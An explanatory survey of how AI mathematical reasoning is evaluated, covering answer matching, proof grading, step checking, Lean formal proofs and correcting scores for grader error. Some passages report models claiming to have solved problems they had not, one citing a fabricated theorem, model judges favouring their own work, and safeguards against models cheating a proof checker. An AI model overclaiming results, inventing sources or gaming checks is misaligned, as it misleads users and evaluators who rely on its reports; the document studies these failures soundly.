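At a = b = c = 1, both expressions equal 6, which rules out a strict inequality in either direction. At a = 4, b = 1 and c = 1/4, the left side is 14.875 and the right side 6.5, which rules out "=" and "≤". Only "≥" and "none of the above" remain, and "≥" is correct. A proof has to cover every a, b and c:

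1. Since b + c ≥ 2√(bc), the first term is at least 2√(bc/a). The same argument applies to the other two terms.
2. The product of √(bc/a) and √(ca/b) is c, so their sum is at least 2√c. Pairing the terms in this way shows that the left side is at least 2(√a + √b + √c).
3. Since abc = 1, √a + √b + √c is at least 3. Replacing one of the two copies of this sum with 3 gives the right side.

Sheng and colleagues used language models to check solutions. One judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked for one fault: generalising from special cases, leaving a logical gap, relying on an unjustified numerical approximation, or calculating incorrectly. A solution passed only if it satisfied all five judges. OpenAI's o1 got the correct final answer on 62.5% of the problems, but only 8.0% of its solutions passed. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, the figures were 71.5% and 6.0%. By these judges'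 standards, 87% of o1's correct answers and 92% of Grok 3 mini's had flawed arguments.

The judges' mistakes could have lowered these scores. On a separate set of solutions, the calculation judge agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, while the other three step judges agreed 91% to 96% of the time. A solution must pass all four, which makes a wrongful rejection more likely. If each judge independently rejected 10% of sound solutions, together they would reject 34%, still far below the 87% needed for judging errors alone to explain o1's fall.

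### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 model-written proofs, each with a human verdict. One part covers 112 problems from MathArena, an established final-answer benchmark. These problems come from the AIME and from contests at Brown, Stanford, and Harvard and MIT. For this part, the team kept only solutions with a correct final answer, and reran a model if its answer was wrong.

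The prompt instructed the models to write a full proof with a boxed answer, explain each step, not skip computations, and say so if they couldn't prove something. The 13 judges had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They saw an official solution where one existed. For most of the project, they also saw a list of possible problems in the model's proof, written by o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict.

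A proof counted as correct if it deserved at least 5 points out of 7. Judges could therefore forgive a small calculation error, a missing but easy edge case, or an omitted step that needed little reasoning. They had to reject a proof that described a difficult step as trivial, left out long algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that they couldn't easily find.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer scores, but when a valid proof was required, Gemini lost only 8% of its score while o3 lost almost 30%.

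Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5% of o3's "answers" contained a correct proof. This could mean 59.5% of its correct answers or 59.5% of all the problems, but the second reading fits the reported figures better. Under the first reading, requiring a proof would have lowered o3's score by 40.5%, well over the reported 30%. If the reported loss is in percentage points, the first reading implies a final-answer score of about 74%. That is low for a model that did about as well as o4-mini, which scored 91.7% on the 2025 AIME in MathArena's own tests.

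If 59.5% is instead a share of all problems, o3 answered between 85% and 89% of them correctly. In that case, between 30% and 33% of its correct answers lacked a valid proof, compared with 8% or 9% of Gemini's. With at most 112 problems per model, chance could move o3's figure by about nine points in either direction.

Failures were more common on harder problems, and geometry had the highest failure rate of the four main subjects. Across the whole corpus, judges often saw models generalise from simple cases. On an olympiad geometry problem, Grok 3 mini checked an equilateral triangle and a few numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the result held for every acute triangle. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. It did so when it seemed stuck.

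DeepSeek-R1 reached a true conclusion through a false step in a proof that, for positive a, b and c with abc = 1,

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1) ≥ 2

R1 correctly showed that the left side is at least 3 − T/3, where T = ∛a + ∛b + ∛c, and that T ≥ 3. But a larger T makes 3 − T/3 smaller, so this bound is at most 2 and doesn't prove that the left side is at least 2. R1 reversed the inequality and claimed that the bound was at least 2.

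The inequality itself is true. Substituting a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³ gives xyz = 1. Since x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y), the denominator a + b + 1 is at least xy(x + y + z), so 1/(a + b + 1) is at most z/(x + y + z). The three such bounds add up to 1. Each fraction on the left is 1 minus one of these reciprocals, so the fractions sum to at least 3 − 1 = 2.

### Stronger models in 2026

The best models now do much better than the models of 2022 and 2025 behind those rates. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProofRank, a benchmark that compares the style of correct proofs and therefore has to filter out flawed ones first. It has 382 contest problems with short answers, and every solution must include a rigorous proof. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, first checks the final answer and then checks that the proof is complete, meaning that every step follows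 from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

The published accuracy figures count only solutions that pass both checks, but they still put an upper limit on the share of correct answers that failed the completeness check. GPT-5.6 Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems, so even if it answered every problem correctly, at most 6.6% of its correct answers failed the completeness check. The limit is 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Qwen3.5-397B, which passed both on 29.3%, the limit is too high to be useful, because wrong answers could account for most of its failures.

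A test of the filter gives a rough estimate, for a mixture of models, of how often solutions with correct answers have flawed proofs. GPT-5.4 judged the full proofs in 200 randomly chosen solutions, and its verdict matched the final-answer check in 73% of them. A wrong answer can hardly come with a valid proof, so nearly all the other 27% must be correct answers whose proofs GPT-5.4 rejected. The rejection rate among correct answers alone would be even higher.

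The filter is somewhat lenient. Petrov and colleagues examined the cases in which it disagreed with GPT-5.4 and found that the filter was wrong in 13, including 10 in which it had accepted an incomplete proof. If it were equally lenient with GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly accepting about 5% of solutions, the limit for that model would rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Problems | Readers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
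|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school arithmetic | Human raters | 3.4% to 19.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Olympiad-style | Graduate students | 50.4% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Inequalities | Language models | 87% (o1), 92% (Grok 3 mini) |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Short-answer contests | Olympiad contestants | 8–9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 30–33% (o3) |
| Petrov and colleagues | Short-answer contests and olympiads | A language model | At most 6.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

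These studies differ in so many ways that comparing two rows is weak evidence about any one cause. Comparisons within a study are more useful. Guo's team applied one standard to all its solutions, and the share with flaws rose from 46% on the Chinese preliminary round to 100% on the IMO, so difficulty matters a great deal, at least for those two models. The model matters too, since o3's rate was more than three times Gemini's on the same contests with the same prompt and panel of judges.

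The effect of strictness is clearest in the GSM8K study, where one system's rate was four times as high if a single rater's objection was enough. Differences in strictness alone could explain some of the gap between studies, because they treated omissions differently. The GSM8K raters looked for wrong steps, Wang's readers also rejected missing steps, and the Open Proof Corpus judges accepted a missing step if it was easy to fill in.

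Asking for a proof can raise or lower the rate. A model told that its argument will be graded may write out steps it would otherwise omit, which lowers the rate. But the request also gives readers grounds to reject a solution they would have accepted as a quick calculation. None of these studies gave the same model the same problems with and without a request for a proof, so they can't show which effect is larger.

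Language models tend to miss flaws in a solution when its final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Sun, Yeo and colleagues planted flaws in solutions to mathematics problems while leaving the final answers correct. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed a premise from the question. Claude Fable 5 marked 83.4% of these solutions as flawed, GPT-5 51.6% and o1 25.2%. All the models did badly when a step was missing. If 30% of solutions are flawed, a reader that catches half of them and raises no false alarms will report a rate of 15%.

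People miss flaws as well. In the same study, 195 adults recruited online recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems, but did little better than chance when a step was missing. They were not mathematicians, so the result is little evidence of how former olympiad contestants would perform. Still, it suggests that omissions are the hardest fault to measure reliably, regardless of who reads the solutions.

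### When a short solution is still a valid one

A terse response may not be evidence of invalid reasoning. Mathematicians leave out steps they could easily supply, and a question that asks for a number doesn't obviously require a full proof. A step missing from the final response may also appear in the model's intermediate reasoning, which ProofRank, for instance, doesn't score.

The objection has little force against the GSM8K results, because raters could fault a solution only for an incorrect step, so a short solution with no false statements would pass. It is stronger against the studies by Wang's and Guo's teams, which count gaps as faults. Guo's error categories don't separate arguments with a missing step from those with a false step, although the 34.1% classed as guesses are hard to explain by brevity alone. IneqMath has a separate judge for gaps, so someone who accepts terse solutions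 could recompute the scores without that judge.

The Open Proof Corpus addresses the objection in its prompt, which told models to justify each step and warned that judges would treat an unexplained step as one the model couldn't explain. A terse solution therefore failed the task as set. But the judges were also told to assume that a model couldn't derive a step it called trivial. That is a reasonable marking rule, but it doesn't test whether the model could derive the step. The gap between o3 and Gemini could reflect worse reasoning, less thorough writing, or both.

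Some of o3's failures may also have been gaps acknowledged in the solution. Across more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the corpus, there were only 114 statements that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of them came from o3. An acknowledged gap leaves a proof incomplete, but it doesn't mislead the reader as a false step would.

ProofRank offers the best evidence that brevity matters. Petrov and colleagues reran the models with a prompt that strongly pushed them to be concise. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 31.7 points, to about 62%, and the median drop across 11 models was 10.9 points, mainly because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol had already written complete proofs for most of these problems, so many of its new failures probably came from what it left out. Gemini 3 Flash, however, gained 5 points.

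Another way to test the objection is to point out the gap and see whether the model can fill it. Sheng and colleagues tried something similar on IneqMath. When they let Gemini 2.5 Pro revise its solutions in response to criticism, the share that passed all five judges rose by 5 points. When they raised o1's length limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens, its score stayed at 8.0%. If the models had known the missing steps and merely left them out, we would expect criticism to produce larger gains, provided it identified the right gaps. On these inequalities, at least, the models of 2025 probably couldn't supply most of the missing steps.

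## Grading proofs, steps and formal proofs instead

An evaluator can check whether a model's argument is valid by examining the argument itself. In proof grading, experts or language models score the whole written solution. In step checking, they judge each step separately, often looking for the first error. With formal proofs, the model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference. All three methods reveal more about the reasoning than answer matching does, but they cost more, and each is prone to different errors.

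### Seven points for a proof

Olympiad graders usually score a solution from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that lists the main parts of a proof and the points for each. A contestant who proves a useful part of the result can score 2 or 3, whereas answer matching allows only 0 or 1.

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows how much this can matter. Contestants must find all positive integers k such that

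(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. At n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. The case k = 2 gives the Catalan numbers, which are always integers, so "all even k" is a natural guess. It is also correct, and answer matching would give it full credit. But proving that every even k works is most of the problem, and a marking scheme might reserve six of the seven points for it.

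Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven models on the six problems of that contest, with four attempts per problem. The organisers publish no official marking schemes, so the team wrote its own. Two experienced olympiad competitors graded each solution independently. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. QwQ found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but then boxed only 2. The team attributes this to training that rewards a boxed final answer.

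Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 of the 42 points (25%), the best result among the models the team counted as available before the problems became public. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 30%. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

A year later, the best models earned nearly full marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, or 160 of 168 points over four attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the month after the contest, scored 98.2%, losing only three points across 24 solutions. The problems and the grading method changed between the two years, but these changes probably don't explain much of the rise from 25% to 95%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47.0% on the 2026 paper, so the problems were not simply easy.

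*Beyond Benchmarks* contrasts the 2026 scores with a best 2025 result of just under 5%. Grok 3 and the original DeepSeek-R1 got that score, so the paper evidently treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as released after the contest.

### A jury of three models

MathArena graded the 2026 contest with a jury of language models and then had people review every solution:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The team had to revise most of the schemes heavily, because some excluded small variations on a valid approach.
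2. Gemini rewrote each solution in a uniform style without changing the mathematics.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored the solution and could run code to check calculations.
4. If the three scores were close, the lowest became the grade. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and scored the solution again, and the lowest new score counted.

The team used the lowest score because language models tend to grade generously. The table shows three models' scores after human review, from the jury, and from each judge's initial marking alone.

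| Graded by | GPT-5.4's solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions | Claude Opus 4.6's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the inflation in Gemini's and Claude's grading is general leniency, with at most a slight self-preference (a judge's bias towards its own work) in Gemini's case. Gemini overrated its own solutions by 11.3 points and Claude's by 19.1. Weaker solutions have more lost points that a judge can wrongly restore, so it is fairer to compare the share restored. Gemini restored 44% of the points its own solutions had lost and 36% of those Claude's had lost. Claude restored 22% for its own solutions and 23% for Gemini's.

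Model judges had been much worse a year earlier. When Petrov and colleagues tried o3-mini as a grader, it gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the human grades but awarded 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI's models.

The close match between the 2026 jury and the human reviewers is weaker evidence of the jury's accuracy than it appears, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations and so did not grade independently. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, and in those cases the reviewers assumed that the jury's three judges had together found every error. The reviewers would therefore probably not have noticed an error that all three judges missed.

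A contest's own graders can provide a more independent check. MathArena submitted AI solutions to the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The graders knew a machine had written them, but not which one. A DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human entrants. The organisers of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer contest did not tell the graders that some entries came from AI.

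### Research problems and expert referees

An olympiad marking scheme draws on known solutions, but a research problem may have only one known proof, and a correct response need not resemble it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, therefore used referees, as a mathematics journal would. They tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. University teams built the other three, which make many calls to public models.

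About 30 experts graded the solutions in June 2026, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. At least two of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and an editorial board then reached one of four decisions. One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
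| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly rescue | 19 |

The top two decisions counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. The system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University passed on six problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA system on five each, and the Princeton system, which had problems with timeouts, on one. ChatGPT's run cost $117, while the Zurich–Aarhus and UCLA runs cost $3,186 and $4,799.

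A flawed solution passes only if it needs no more than minor revisions. When in doubt, referees had to ask whether they would trust another specialist to fix the error without checking the correction. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold between minor and major revisions somewhat murky and gives the best system's score as six or seven. The referees also debated whether one solution to Problem 8 deserved major revisions or rejection. It relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but that would take substantial work to prove.

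Problem 5 was to prove or disprove that a certain random process has at most one invariant distribution (one that the process leaves unchanged). The statement is true, and ChatGPT submitted what it presented as a complete proof. The referees rejected the proof because it cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only almost everywhere, which allows for exceptions of probability zero. A benchmark that stored "true" as the reference answer would have marked the response correct. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to find the error.

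On Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the result from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. The referees found that the systems wrote out routine steps in meticulous detail and skimmed over the hardest ones. A grader who checks a few steps at random would therefore overrate the proof.

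### How often graders are wrong

Expert graders also disagree with one another. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about a tenth of the proofs, and the judges gave the same verdict, correct or incorrect, on 90.4% of these.

An error rate for a single judge follows from this figure under a simple model. Suppose that each judge is wrong with probability p on every proof, independently of the other judge. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

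(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

1. Expanding and rearranging gives p² − p + 0.048 = 0.
2. The smaller solution is p = (1 − √0.808)/2, which is about 0.05.
3. The other solution is about 0.95, which would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.

The 5% estimate assumes that the judges make errors independently. They may not, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see, and for most of the project both judges saw the same list of possible problems, written by a language model. If 5% of the proofs contained a flaw that every judge missed, the judges would agree on all of those proofs, and the same calculation would give an error rate of about 5% on the rest. Each judge would then be wrong on about 10% of all proofs, even though the agreement rate would still be 90.4%.

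The errors are also unlikely to be symmetrical, since Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. In the extreme case, judges never reject a sound proof but miss a share q of the flawed ones. The roughly 57% of proofs marked incorrect would then all be flawed. A second judge would pass a share q of them, and the reverse disagreement would be equally common, so the rate of disagreement would be 2 × 0.57 × q = 0.096, which makes q about 8%. The flawed proofs that judges missed would make up about 5% of the corpus but roughly an eighth of the 43% marked correct, so the error rate among proofs that pass can be much higher than the overall rate.

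Graders agree less when they use the full scale. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planted errors meant to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the 48 solutions and came within one point on 85%. They still agreed with each other more closely than any of 20 language models agreed with the expert grades. One-point disagreements have little effect on an average score, but they can change whether a proof near the pass mark passes.

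The team also proposed a grading method in which a model writes an argument for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges how fair these arguments are, concentrating on the most promising grades. Its grading error was 14% lower than that of an earlier method.

Judges that do well on solutions written by language models may do worse on human ones. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 exam answers by high-school students. The best model matched the expert's score on 38% of the answers, and each model was off by at least two points on more than a quarter. A second person regraded 50 of the answers, matching the first grader on 82% and never differing by two points or more. All four models did better on model-written solutions to the same problems, where the share of matching scores ranged from 37% to 68%.

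Part of the gap comes from marking conventions. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the main problem was how severely to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake where the human graders did not. A marking scheme that settles such cases would remove some of the disagreement. In 20 others, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

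Several judges can be stricter or more lenient than one, depending on how an evaluator combines their verdicts. Suppose each of three judges passes 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and they err independently.

| Rule for passing a proof | Sound proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| At least two of three accept | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| All three accept | 72.9% | 0.8% |

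Real judges share mistakes, so they would gain less than this. Still, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same pattern, with requiring unanimity improving precision and a majority vote improving recall. It also found that the best inexpensive open models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as well as the leading models, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Which open model did best varied between samples.

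### Finding the first wrong step

A grade out of 7 doesn't show where an argument failed. ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels, tests whether a judge can find the first error. The judge reads a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*). The judge therefore doesn't have to grade later steps, which may follow correctly from a false one.

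One of the solutions computes tan 315°. It states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, and concludes that the tangent is −1. Both signs are wrong, but the tangent is the sine divided by the cosine, so the errors cancel and the answer is correct. Answer matching would accept this solution, while a step check should flag the claim about the signs.

ProcessBench combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1, the score is

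F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A judge that never reports an error has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores 0. An ordinary average would give it 50%.

A step check can also fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics. On the tangent problem, GPT-4 identified the same false claim as the human annotator but called it step 3 instead of step 2, so it received no credit. ProcessBench numbers the steps from 0, and a judge that counts from 1 would make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 named the right step in fewer than 8% of the flawed solutions, a surprisingly low figure that miscounting may partly explain.

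Long solutions make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently, a sound solution with 20 steps passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Omissions are hard to detect because a judge that reports errors by step number has no number to give for a missing step.

### When a step check repays its cost

A step check can also serve as a filter, so that users see only answers whose steps pass. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested such a system with open models. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a list of steps, each with a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem to support it. Judges then check the steps. The system may attempt repairs, and finally it either certifies the answer or declines to give one. These are the results for its strongest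 configuration:

| Test | Correct without checking | Attempts certified | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (first 100 problems) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

On MATH-500, the unchecked model was wrong on about 3 attempts in 100. The filter removed about 2 of those wrong answers, but it also withheld about 11 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. On GPQA, the filter removed more wrong answers than correct ones. The AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers.

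A simpler filter might work as well with about the same amount of output. The step check used about as much text per GPQA problem as eight ordinary solutions, so Gupta and colleagues had the model solve each problem eight times and kept only the answers on which enough attempts agreed. This vote also produced answers to 35% of the problems, and 82.9% of those answers were correct. The step check was 4.8 points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

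Many of the refusals were not caused by bad reasoning. In a test run with a weaker configuration, 88 of 100 problems ran to completion, but 52 of those 88 never reached a judge because the rewriting model didn't produce a valid list of steps. Treating every refusal as a flawed argument repeats the mistake of marking an unreadable answer wrong.

The accuracy figures also come from answer matching, so they don't show that the certified arguments were valid. When other language models read the 105 certified GPQA arguments without the answer key, they accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of them, although 87.6% of the answers were correct. Nobody checked these verdicts against human experts or formal proofs, so these models may have been too strict, or the step check too lenient.

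### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user states a theorem and writes a proof, and a small core program checks that every inference follows from the definitions and a short list of axioms. Nobody has to judge whether a proof gives enough detail, because the program rejects any proof with a gap.

The inequality from the earlier discussion of guessing, with S = a³b + b³c + c³a and a² + b² + c² = 3, looks like this in Lean:

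`theorem bound (a b c : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 3) : a^3*b + b^3*c + c^3*a ≤ 3`

The symbol ℝ means that a, b and c are real numbers, and h is the name of the condition. A proof could supply the sum-of-squares identity, which Lean can check by expanding both sides.

Suppose the translator writes ℕ, the natural numbers, instead of ℝ. The only natural numbers whose squares add up to 3 are 1, 1 and 1, so the theorem reduces to 3 ≤ 3. Lean accepts a short, valid proof of this, but the difficult part of the problem has disappeared. Even a proof of the version with ℝ would not show that 3 is the maximum, because that version leaves out the claim that S can equal 3.

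Other translation errors are harder to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, and so does dividing a real number by zero, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different. Two conditions may also accidentally contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable.

MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark, which contains 41 theorems from recent research papers, has several safeguards against such errors. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations into formal statements were not good enough, so the team used GPT-5.4. Each formal statement had to pass checks by both Gemini and GPT-5.4 that it matched the original theorem, and a human expert then checked it. To prevent cheating, the grading program puts the original formal statement back into every submission and rejects proofs that add axioms. A tool called Comparator also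 checks that the model has not changed the meaning of familiar notation.

These precautions make a pass strong evidence, but a failure is much weaker evidence of bad reasoning, because a model may have a sound argument and be unable to write it in Lean. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two formats on problems from the Putnam contest. They gave the model writing in ordinary language the final answer, which the formal version also includes. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems in ordinary language as the best specialised model solved in Lean. In May 2026, the best score on ArXivLean was 17%, or 7 of the 41 theorems, and each GPT-5.4 attempt cost nearly $10.

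### Open problems on a fixed budget

Formal proofs are especially useful for unsolved problems, where no reference answer exists and experts may need weeks to check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose ones that seemed important and difficult. A model has $300 and 72 hours for each problem and must produce a Lean proof or disproof.

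In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ran out of budget. With larger budgets and further attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, each costing more than $300. The 3% score therefore depends on the spending limit as well as on mathematical ability. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and the extra attempts brought the total to more than $220,000.

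Writing a result in Lean can take far more work than explaining it to a mathematician. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. The paper could cite that theorem, but the formal proof had to derive it.

The statements also need checking. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. Those 18 passed an initial review, but Epoch AI says its staff are not Lean experts, and it was seeking further review. A faulty translation is often much easier to prove or disprove than the real problem, so errors are likely to be more common among solved statements than in the whole set. Rechecking each statement after a model solves it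 would take little effort, because so few have been solved.

### One inequality under three checks

| Check | What a pass shows | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof grading | Graders found the argument correct and complete enough | Expert time, such as 30 referees for 39 research solutions | Overlooking a flaw |
| Step check | Judges found no wrong step | Computation, about eight solutions' worth of output per problem in one study | Missing an omission, or failing before any judge reads the steps |
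| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from Lean's axioms | Writing the statement and proof, up to $300 per attempt on an Erdős problem | Proving the wrong statement, or failing to formalise a sound argument |

These differences can lead to opposite verdicts on the same solution. Answer matching accepts a response that tries only a = b = c = 1 and concludes that the maximum is S = 3. A proof grader might give it one point for showing that S can reach 3. All the calculations are right, so a step check catches the fault only if the judge treats the unsupported claim about the maximum as a wrong step. Lean cannot verify the maximum from this response because the response doesn't prove the upper bound.

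Another response gives the full sum-of-squares proof but mistypes one minus sign in the identity. A human grader would probably recognize the intended identity and give the proof 6 or 7 points. A strict search for the first error rejects the proof at that line, and Lean rejects it until someone corrects the sign. Both the high score and the rejection are defensible, because the idea is right but the identity as written is false.

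Evaluators can use one method to measure the errors of another. Gupta and colleagues suggest writing some of their certified arguments in Lean, which would show how often the language-model judges had accepted invalid arguments. Someone would still have to check that each formal statement matches the original problem.

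## Correcting scores and choosing a check

An evaluator who knows a checker's error rates can calculate how they affect a model's score. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of its final answers that are correct. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

### From the observed score to the true one

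Correct answers make up a share a of all responses, and the checker accepts 1 − FNR of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − a, and the checker accepts a share FPR of those. The benchmark therefore reports

observed = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

Collecting the terms in a gives observed = FPR + a(1 − FPR − FNR), and solving for a gives

a = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). One of their examples is a judge with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 30%. Suppose it grades 1,000 responses, 600 of them correct. It accepts 540 of the correct responses and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so the observed score is 66%. The correction gives (0.66 − 0.30)/(1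 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60, the true accuracy.

The same judge understates a strong model's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy is 0.81 + 0.03 = 84%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true accuracy a equals FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is 75% for this judge.

The denominator, 1 − FPR − FNR, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A small J makes the correction unstable, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates. The corrected score can even fall outside the range 0–100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to judgements of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected percentages were negative. One of the two error rates was estimated from three human labels.

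### How a checker can reverse a ranking

Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer but has more trouble reading one model's answers than another's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 2% |
| Observed score | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| Corrected with a shared FNR of 5% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Corrected with each model's own FNR | 95.0% | 92.0% |

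Model A's true accuracy is 3 points higher than model B's, but its observed score is 2.8 points lower. An evaluator who pools both models' responses might estimate an FNR of 5% and divide both scores by 0.95. This raises both scores but leaves B ahead. Any other shared error rates would also leave B ahead as long as J is positive, because the formula then gives the model with the higher observed score the higher corrected score. Ranking the models correctly requires separate error rates for each. If B's FNR is 2%, A's observed score is lower than B's once A's FNR exceeds about 5.1%.

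*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* contains a real reversal of this kind. After Qwen3-14B was trained to write more concisely, its MATH-500 score by Math-Verify fell from 94.5% to 91.0%. When the checker also read unboxed "Answer:" lines, the trained model scored 96.5% and the original at most 95.3%, a gain of at least a point. The post advises using the same checker for every model in a comparison. That is necessary but not enough, since Math-Verify scored both versions here and missed more of the trained model's correct answers. The more permissive checker may also have accepted some wrong answers, because it gives each response two chances to match.

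Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly a shared correction can fail. The data come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key supplies the true accuracies. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying one correction to both models widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, a clear sign that the two models should not share a correction.

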